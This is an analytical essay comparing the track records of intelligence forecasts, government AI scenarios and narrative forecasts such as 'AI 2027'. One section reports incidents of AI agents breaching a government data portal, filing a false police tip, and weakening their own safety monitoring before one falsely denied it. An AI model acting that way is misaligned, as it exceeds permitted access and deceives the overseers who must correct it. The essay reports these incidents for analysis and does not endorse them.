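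The reports' wording was a large part of the problem. On 22 of the 83 questions where at least two analysts read the same report, their interpretations differed by 50 points or more. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objects that the readers' own opinions influenced their interpretations, so the study did not cleanly measure the reports. He also used the study's data to score the readers' personal forecasts.

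| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Probability the readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecast before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast after reading the report | 0.150 |

Individual analysts thus did about as well as a market with thousands of participants, and perhaps slightly better after reading the reports. This suggests that the reports contained useful information even though the forecasts in them were poor. In 32 of the 37 cases where readers moved away from a report's forecast, their own forecast improved.

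None of these scores is impressive. Only 18 of the 99 events occurred, so someone who gave every event an 18% chance would have scored about 0.15 (0.18 × 0.82), better than the market and as good as the best of the readers' forecasts. Nobody knew that figure in advance, but a forecaster could have guessed that most of the events warned about would not happen by the deadline. Events that the reports seemed to give a 60% to 80% chance happened a third of the time. The American reports were therefore too alarmist, whereas the Canadian ones were too cautious, and a correction that improved one agency's forecasts would have worsened the other's.

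Mandel proposes a fairer test, in which analysts using ordinary methods and participants in the market answer the same questions, with some analysts expressing their forecasts in words and others in numbers. The test would cost little compared with what is at stake in the decisions that rely on such forecasts.

### Tournaments

The intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, tested forecasting methods in a tournament between research teams. Horowitz, in *Good judgment in forecasting international affairs and an invitation for season 3*, writes that IARPA had posed about 100 to 150 questions a year since 2011. The Good Judgment Project, a team based at the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*.

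*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) examines more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events, made over two years by 743 of the project's participants. The same people tended to do well throughout, so their success was not just luck. They had greater cognitive ability, knew more about politics and were more open-minded than the others. Training in probability helped, and people who shared information in teams did about 10% better than people working alone. An agency could adopt both practices without hiring anyone. The tournament compared research teams with one another, so winning it did not prove that outsiders forecast better than analysts with access to secret information.

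### From months to decades

Skill at forecasts like these may not carry over to a scenario set 15 years ahead. Suppose a government has a 1% chance of falling in any month. A forecaster who predicts that it will survive has a 97% chance of being right over three months (0.99³) but a 16% chance over 15 years (0.99¹⁸⁰). A long-range forecaster has to predict which changes will come and how they will combine. Feedback also comes too slowly to learn from. *Global Trends 2040*, published in 2021, cannot be fully scored until 2040.

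The evidence on long-range political forecasts is discouraging. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and Tetlock wrote in Foreign Policy that most experts predict events five years ahead only slightly better than chance (quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting*, 2012). Daniel Kahneman, introducing Tetlock's *How to Win at Forecasting*, called accurate long-term political forecasting practically impossible.

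Technology may be easier to forecast. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 81 forecasts about land warfare technology, nearly all for 2020. Five writers made them between 1991 and 2000, including an army intelligence officer who put his in a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had built and tested the system it described, put it on sale or begun to use it, even experimentally.

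The average mark was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, command systems and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. A study of predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000 similarly found that those about computing and communications were far more accurate than those about other fields, possibly because steady trends in the cost and power of computers were already visible in 1967.

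Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study in which only 14% of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. In the 2013 study, a prediction 20 years ahead had to come true within six years of the stated date. A drone that arrived ten years early would fail that test but pass Kott and Perconti's. Forecasters may be fairly good at naming technologies that will exist but poor at predicting when they will arrive, which would make their forecasts less useful to a ministry deciding whether to prepare for AGI in this budget or the next one.

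The average also hides disagreements between the authors. One predicted that no ground vehicle or aircraft would carry laser weapons in 2020, while two others predicted aircraft with lasers that could destroy other aircraft. A planner in 2000 would have had to choose between them. More seriously, Kott and Perconti scored only technologies that at least one author had predicted. They did not count inventions that all five missed, although they consider such failures as serious as false predictions.

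### Attempts to grade *Global Trends*

Scoring only what a report predicts, and not what it omits, would also overstate the accuracy of the US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* reports. The edition of January 2001, published eight months before September 11, stated that terrorists would keep finding ways to attack American military and diplomatic facilities abroad. According to the Washington Times (2012), it mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor the possibility of an attack on American soil. The prediction was true, so a scorer who checked the report line by line would mark it correct. The 1997 edition correctly predicted that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010, but marking this correct would not show whether the council had foreseen the American invasion that removed him.

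Horowitz and Tetlock reviewed the series in 2012. Their main complaint was that the reports treated "the conventional wisdom of the present as the blueprint for the future" (quoted in Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030*). They wanted the council to assign more explicit and testable probabilities, according to Duck of Minerva's *Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012). But they also valued the process, which brought analysts together with outsiders and made policymakers think beyond the current week (quoted in Giddy Minds, 2012).

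Wirtz and George later assessed the forecasts in *Global Trends 2025* and found several analytical biases. *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (Political Science Quarterly, 2022) quotes their view that scholars and practitioners have spent little time finding out what makes such forecasts accurate or why important developments go unnoticed. Neither review produced a scorecard comparable to the Canadian one.

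*Global Trends* is hard to score for accuracy, largely because of its wording. Even in the Canadian division, where analysts tried to be specific, Mandel and Barnes could find both a number and a clear outcome for only 1,562 of the 2,315 forecasts, about two-thirds. *Global Trends* used "could" and "may" much more, and a statement such as the 2021 edition's that AGI "may" emerge will be correct whatever happens.

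### Experts have underestimated AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to score, because many predict results on a particular test. In 2021 forecasters expected the best score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to rise from 44% to 57.1%. It reached 67.5%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

A 2022 tournament gathered predictions from 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Better language models contributed to all four outcomes, so the forecasting errors were not independent. But the same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that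 remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

Superforecasters may have done worse on AI because they expect things to change slowly, which helps when forecasting politics. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

The institute now surveys a large panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. People had already solved one of these seven famous mathematics problems. The experts' figure for 2030 was 20%, according to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, Navier-Stokes, in September 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician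 just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* report two later surveys of the panel, which also produced forecasts that events quickly overtook or nearly overtook.

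| Subject | Date of forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 | 8.6% chance by 2025 from experts, 2.3% from superforecasters | Achieved in July 2025 |
| Best score on a set of very hard programming problems | Late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
| AI helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 2025 | 20% chance by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |
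| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The programming result looks like five years of progress in a few weeks, but it is less dramatic than that. The set had only 15 problems, and the new model solved five. Earlier models had already solved three between them, though no single one had solved more than one. The mathematical results are harder to explain away. Even after OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems in October 2026, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a huge surprise, writes Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

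Strict wording can make forecasters look more wrong than they were. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, had a median answer of December 2035 in mid-2026, based on only 17 people's forecasts. The question requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so a computer-checked proof that a mathematician obtained by guiding Claude does not count.

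Test scores are also an imperfect guide to when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people can expect rapid gains on tests and still think AGI is decades away if they doubt that the tests measure what matters. In the spring of 2026, the panel's median expert expected most of the panel to agree that AGI existed by 2050, 24 years away, assuming that they agreed at some point this century. The median forecast in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), was 2047, also 24 years away. The two surveys used different questions and respondents, but both results fit an old tendency to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the current date.

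In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk by 2100, so short-term records would not have helped a ministry choose between their long-term views.

AI systems may soon make many short-term forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were about as accurate as superforecasters. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects that the human scores in that comparison date from 2024. In a Metaculus tournament in early 2026, professional forecasters still narrowly beat the AI systems across 297 questions, all of which had answers by May.

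## Official AI scenarios compared with narrative forecasts

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI, but government scenarios or narrative forecasts may have done better. Narrative forecasts are detailed stories of how events will unfold, written outside any official process. Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of these with government scenarios. Such a comparison would require officials and independent writers to answer the same questions on the same day, and judges to mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. The next best method is to mark both groups' published work by the same rules.

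### Two stories about the near future

Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote a history of 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026. In the story, companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars training their biggest models in 2023, amid wild excitement. In 2024 they refine those models instead of building much bigger ones. By 2025 the best results come from "bureaucracies", Kokotajlo's name for groups of models that call on one another and work for longer before answering. In 2026 AI assistants become useful for serious work, and AI propaganda has helped split the internet into hostile camps.

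*AI 2027* (2025), which Kokotajlo wrote with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research and creates a superintelligence in 2027. The team drew on trends, expert comments and wargames, so its methods overlap with official ones. But GO-Science wrote five separate futures without assigning them probabilities, whereas the 2021 essay follows a single path, as does *AI 2027* until late 2027, when it splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Both narratives give dates and often numbers.

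Kokotajlo did not expect every detail to prove correct. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims. He still writes stories because spelling out each step can show that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed, and can raise questions nobody has asked. Officials defend their scenarios in much the same way.

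### Twelve statements and their marks

The table gives the date each statement was written and the period it refers to. A statement counts as right if events had matched it by 5 December 2026, and wrong if they had not, even if the event came a little early or late. It counts as too vague if no event by that date could have contradicted it.

| Statement | Written | Refers to | What happened | Mark |
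|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Trends 2040*: AGI "may" emerge | March 2021 | No date | Either outcome fits | Too vague |
| GO-Science: "a few large technology companies are likely to dominate Frontier AI" | January 2024 | The next few years | They still dominated it in 2026 | Right |
| GO-Science: "Highly capable open source AI systems could also emerge" | January 2024 | No date | They did, but "could" fits either outcome | Too vague |
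| GO-Science, AI Disappoints: investment in AI collapses | January 2024 | 2025 | The largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025 | Wrong |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency: AI agents carry out a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 or early 2026 | No such attack | Wrong |
| *What 2026 looks like*: "The chip shortage starts to finally let up" | August 2021 | 2024 | It got worse | Wrong |
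| *What 2026 looks like*: "What's cool is making them run longer" | August 2021 | 2025 | Leading models now reason at length before answering | Right |
| *What 2026 looks like*: "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned" | August 2021 | 2026 | Assistants shop and send email for paying customers | Right |
| *What 2026 looks like*: new AI products "haven't accelerated world GDP growth yet" | August 2021 | 2026 | No clear acceleration | Right |
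| *What 2026 looks like*: "The Internet is now divided into territories" | August 2021 | 2026 | Political opponents still share the big platforms | Wrong |
| *AI 2027*: AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | Wrong |
| *AI 2027*: the leading AI company's annualised revenue reaches $55 billion | April 2025 | End of 2026 | Anthropic passed it | Right |

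Kokotajlo's forecast about assistants was unusually close. He imagined people telling an assistant to buy a USB stick. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. The agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

The economic data for 2026 also fit the 2021 story. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, but calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), growth in output per hour was near the bottom of its range over the previous two years. These figures cover only the United States, where the leading Western AI companies are based.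 But Kokotajlo underestimated how many people would use AI. He had expected hundreds of millions to talk to chatbots regularly by 2026, and told Collier early that year that the number was already in the billions.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). *AI 2027* also valued the leading company at $2.5 trillion. In an exchange published by Second Thoughts, one of its authors acknowledged that valuations had at first lagged well behind the scenario, but thought they were about on trend some months later.

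Twelve statements are too few for a reliable hit rate, and a different twelve could reverse the ranking. The collapse of investment and the attack on Los Angeles should also carry little weight, because GO-Science and RAND offered them as premises for planning. Without these two, the official work has one correct statement and two that could not have failed. All seven statements from the narratives could have failed, and three did. The clearest difference is therefore that the narratives contained riskier predictions. Nearly all the statements about AI in *Global Trends 2040* are undated or concern the late 2030s, so few can be checked yet.

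### Fuller gradings of the two stories

Others have assessed many more of Kokotajlo's claims. *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) covers 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024.

| Year described | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

This is an impressive record for an essay written in 2021, but not as good as the essay's reputation suggests. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the later scenario, writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then immediately lists exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, two years earlier than in the story. AI became good at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, three years before it does in the story, and the predicted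 wave of AI propaganda did not arrive.

The grader spent about an hour scoring Kokotajlo's predictions, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. The most impressive hits included the prediction that a model's revenue would cover its training costs within about a year, and an estimate of the computing power the largest training run would use in 2024. The grader had the impression that Kokotajlo's technical claims did better than his claims about society. GO-Science's scenarios mostly concern society, the harder subject to predict.

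Kokotajlo tells Collier that he overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. He had also expected developers to train assistants on video games, but did not foresee how expensive processing the images would be or how little revenue it would bring. He is unsure whether his propaganda forecast was wrong or the effect is hidden, since the people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results. If he can still defend that forecast when nobody sees the predicted effect, it was probably too vague.

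For *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project graded its own work. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports how fast the world moved compared with the story:

Pace = time the story allowed for a change / time the change actually took

For example, in the story, the leading company's valuation rises from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, which is a little under half the predicted pace. In the story, scores on the programming test rise by 13 percentage points, from 72% to 85%, but actual scores rose by 2.5 points.

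Across all its numerical predictions, the project puts the pace at about 65%. It averaged each category before combining them. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but the seven predictions about computing power would have dominated the result. The project chose the less flattering method, which makes its self-assessment more credible.

In the story, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that speed, the period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which moves the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A ministry could use the corrected dates only if later steps slip by about as much as earlier ones. A critic in the Second Thoughts exchange questions this, asking whether better programming will lead to fully automated AI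 research or whether softer skills are needed too. If they are, progress could follow the story closely up to the most important step and then stop.

Measuring pace also does not penalise a forecast for getting the date wrong, just as Kott and Perconti's scoring did not when a technology arrived earlier than forecast. This is a drawback for planners, who often need the date.

The project judged most of its non-numerical predictions to be on pace, but some of them were easy to get right. It concedes that its description of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already true on publication. One reader objected that the story's claim about companies updating models "frequently" included no number. One of the clear misses was the size of the leading company's lead, which the story put at three to nine months. The project now estimates that the real lead was two months at most.

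The same grading allows a rough comparison with ordinary forecasters surveyed about AI in 2025. They expected a score of 88% on the programming test by the end of the year. The result was 81%, so they were too optimistic, as *AI 2027* had been. But they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. *AI 2027* did better on revenue, although the questions were not identical. It predicted $18 billion for the leading company alone, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

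*AI 2027* faces a harder test at the end of 2026. Its forecasting model implies that AI will by then succeed 80% of the time at programming tasks that take a person about three working weeks. In May 2026, the task length at that success rate was 3.1 hours, so it would have to double more than five times in under eight months.

### Slow Burn after five months

GO-Science published its new scenarios on 15 June 2026. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI systems in 2030 remain "limited at producing novel insights". Both scenarios have the lowest capability score, which GO-Science uses for AI that supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs".

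OpenAI's Navier-Stokes solution followed in September, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. On 24 November OpenAI released AI solutions to two more problems, which the researcher Sophie Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) as the big open problems in optimisation. One solution is a new kind of efficient method for linear programming, a standard way of finding the best plan within fixed limits. It is hard to call systems with this record limited at producing novel insights. In Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028, so AI in 2030 should be able to do at least what it did in 2026.

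GO-Science has a reasonable defence. A computer can check a proof, and Slow Burn already has AI outperforming experts in fields where answers are easy to verify, including optimisation. Mathematical proofs are little evidence of whether AI can have good new ideas in social policy, where a test may take years and its result may still be disputed. The word "autonomously" also matters, because a mathematician guided Claude to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

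But the sentence about novel insights was clearly out of date, at least for mathematics, within five months of publication. It is fair to judge its accuracy even though GO-Science did not offer Slow Burn as a prediction, because a score of 1 is supposed to be the lower limit of what is plausible by 2030, and that limit can be wrong.

The rest of the scenario has held up better. In it, AI adds little to economic growth and most job losses stay within certain roles and sectors, which is consistent with the productivity figures for 2026. A treasury could therefore keep using Slow Burn as it is. A body that funds research should first rewrite the passage on capability, for example by limiting the weakness to fields where nobody can check a new idea quickly.

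### Agents on government systems

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In a similar case at Anthropic, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and police were angry about a two-month delay, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

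RAND's Robot Insurgency was right that AI agents would get into systems without permission, but it greatly overstated the damage for the period it covered. It also assumed that officials would know about the attack at once but struggle to identify the attacker. In the Australian incident, the developer's agent was responsible, and the government was not told for about three months. Preparing for RAND's scenario, for example with better tools for tracing an attack, would not have shortened that delay, but a legal duty to report incidents within days might have.

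*AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots insulted and threatened users. AI Futures Project acknowledges a possible exception in 2025, when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", although users had partly provoked it. The breaches of 2026 fall outside the period the prediction covered, but they show that the improvement did not continue.

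The 2021 essay's picture of AI deception in 2024 is too optimistic if extended to 2026. Its AI systems make silly mistakes and pursue the wrong goals openly, so people soon notice and correct them. In October 2026, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reported two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it.

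The closest match in the official work is the disobedient agent that the Ottawa scenario Precarious Precipice mentions in passing, but that agent works for the government, whereas the one in Australia belonged to a foreign company that did not have to follow the ministry's rules. RAND's European exercises came close to the problem of reporting, because ministers had to rely on the developer's account of its own model. An organiser could combine the disobedient agent with the reporting problem by running a crisis in which the company has known about the disobedience for three months and the cabinet learns of it from a journalist.

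### Allowing for time, luck and breadth

The dates in the table of twelve range from a few months to five years ahead, so a simple count is misleading. The share of Kokotajlo's predictions that came true fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. That drop rests on only 25 predictions and could be chance, but accuracy would be expected to fall as forecasts reach further ahead. Most of the graded predictions in *AI 2027* were for only a few months ahead, so its misses are harder to excuse.

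Comparing works written at about the same time removes some of this problem. *Global Trends 2040* and *What 2026 looks like* appeared five months apart in 2021, before most people had heard of large language models. A reader would have learned much more about AI in 2025 from the essay, although several of its claims turned out to be false. But the council had to cover the whole world over the next nineteen years, while Kokotajlo covered one technology over the next five. His advantage may come entirely from knowing the subject well and choosing a short horizon, rather than from telling a story.

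There is also the problem that people remember the stories that came true. Suppose 50 people had written detailed AI stories in 2021, and each had a 2% chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo by luck alone. The chance that at least one of them would succeed is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Nobody knows how many narrative forecasts like the 2021 essay were written, or how likely one was to succeed by luck. Kokotajlo wrote his for a workshop on such forecasts, and a fairer test would score everything the participants produced there. This problem affects *AI 2027* less, because it was famous before most of its dates arrived and had promised specifics that anyone could check. Its score of 65% on pace is therefore better evidence about narrative forecasting than the 2021 essay's more flattering record.

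Sets of scenarios have a different advantage, which is breadth. The five scenarios in GO-Science's 2023 set score AI capability in 2030 at 1, 3, 4, 5 and 5, covering four of the five possible scores. If every score were equally likely, the set would have an 80% chance of including the right one, compared with 20% for a single story. But each scenario also has scores for access, safety, use and global cooperation. Five axes with five possible scores each give 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, and the set contains five of them. One of the scenarios could therefore very easily be right about capability, but it is extremely unlikely that any will be right about everything. Anyone grading the scenarios fairly would decide in advance how many scores have to match.

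### Writers famous for something else

A less selective sample comes from science fiction writers. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a study that Karnofsky commissioned from Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research. It covers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. Karnofsky chose them because they had thought about future technology but were famous for entertaining readers, so they were not selected for successful predictions. The researchers ignored the fiction and searched about a third of the writers' essays, interviews and other non-fiction for predictions. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead.

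| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right | Difficult predictions, leaving out ambiguous ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 35% | 10 of 21 right |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 40% | 14 of 24 right |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 28% | 1 of 17 right |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would study documents and read books on a telephone's screen, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky considers the overall record mediocre but far from hopeless, given how little effort the writers put into their predictions. He admits there is no clear standard for a good score, because a good score depends on how obvious each prediction was.

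*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* used the same marking scheme, with 0 for wrong, 1 for ambiguous and 2 for right. Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 (1.34 if calculated from the yearly counts) and Asimov 0.82. Most of the gap between them may come from the lead times, since Asimov looked an average of 36 years ahead. But accuracy does not fall steadily with distance. Kokotajlo got 44% right at three years, and the science fiction writers together got 37% right at 30 years or more. Writers who look further ahead tend to make broader claims, often without a date, which are easier to get right.

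Herman Kahn, who did much to invent the scenario method, is the most relevant comparison for official scenarios. Karnofsky cites an assessment of *The Year 2000*, by Kahn and Anthony Wiener, that found about 45% of the book's forecasts accurate. The three science fiction writers got 44% right, excluding ambiguous predictions. Different people scored different predictions, so the similarity is partly a coincidence. Still, the figures give no sign that a professional scenario writer was more accurate than novelists. One reviewer also interpreted Kahn and Wiener as 90% to 95% confident in their forecasts, which would make them badly overconfident.

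Luu, a blogger, reached a harsher conclusion from a different sample, Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He could not score everyone on the list, but all those he did score had poor records. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. An admirer of the inventor Ray Kurzweil had claimed 86% accuracy for a list of his predictions, but Luu scored the same list at 7%. The size of that gap shows how much a score depends on who does the scoring, which is a reason for caution about any score that one person produced in an hour.

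Luu had to rely on memory to find people with good records, which he accepts may have biased the sample. The accurate forecasters mostly knew their field in depth and had learned from past mistakes, while the inaccurate ones applied one big idea to everything. One forecaster was right every time, mainly by betting against other people's rash predictions. A high score can therefore come from caution, and a government that wanted only accuracy would get a series of safe statements much like the Canadian AI Risk Inventory.

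### What an accurate exercise changed

GO-Science would object to most of this marking, because it offers its scenarios as aids to preparation, not as predictions. The objection is sound, but the scenarios must then be judged by whether anybody prepared. The AI exercises are too recent and too poorly documented to be judged this way. A pandemic exercise from 2019 is a better case, because a pandemic began soon afterwards.

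The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a four-day exercise the department ran in August 2019, after two tabletop exercises and a seminar. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council. In the scenario, a new strain of bird flu begins in China and travellers spread it around the world. The projected American toll was 110 million people ill, 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000 dead, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *Government Exercise Warned of Pandemic Last Year* (2020).

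The exercise featured a different kind of virus from the one that causes COVID-19, but it revealed many of the problems that arose in the pandemic. HHS was supposed to lead the response but could not assign tasks to other departments, and participants were unsure who was responsible for what. HHS would also need more than $10 billion immediately, which it did not have. The country could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccines, and imports would not fill the gap because every other country would want them too. States didn't know how to request supplies, and they closed their schools at different times.

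The New York Times found, and HuffPost repeated, that the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons. The government is usually criticised for doing nothing, but it had little time. The official in charge signed the summary of findings on 9 December 2019, and American health officials learned of the outbreak in China on 30 December. Even counting from a draft in October, nobody could have built a mask industry in time, although agreeing who was in charge would have been much quicker.

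The failure to act on older warnings is harder to excuse. HHS had designed the exercise around lessons from the 2009 flu pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks, and its report states that the exercise "confirmed" the gaps. A majority report from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) found that officials and experts had warned about deficient planning for decades. Crimson Contagion therefore deserves less credit for foresight than it usually gets, and the government is more to blame for failing to act in the years before it than in the few weeks after.

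Participants may still have responded better in 2020 because they had met their counterparts and rehearsed some of the decisions. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing the 12 states that took part with similar states that did not, although the states that joined may have been better prepared to begin with.

GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) found that lessons were lost partly because federal agencies, which held 74 joint exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019, did not routinely work together to look for recurring problems. Players in RAND's AGI exercises have also repeatedly asked for quick analysis of unfamiliar AI systems. Future exercises will probably produce the same request unless some office has the job of tracking such requests and the budget to act on them.
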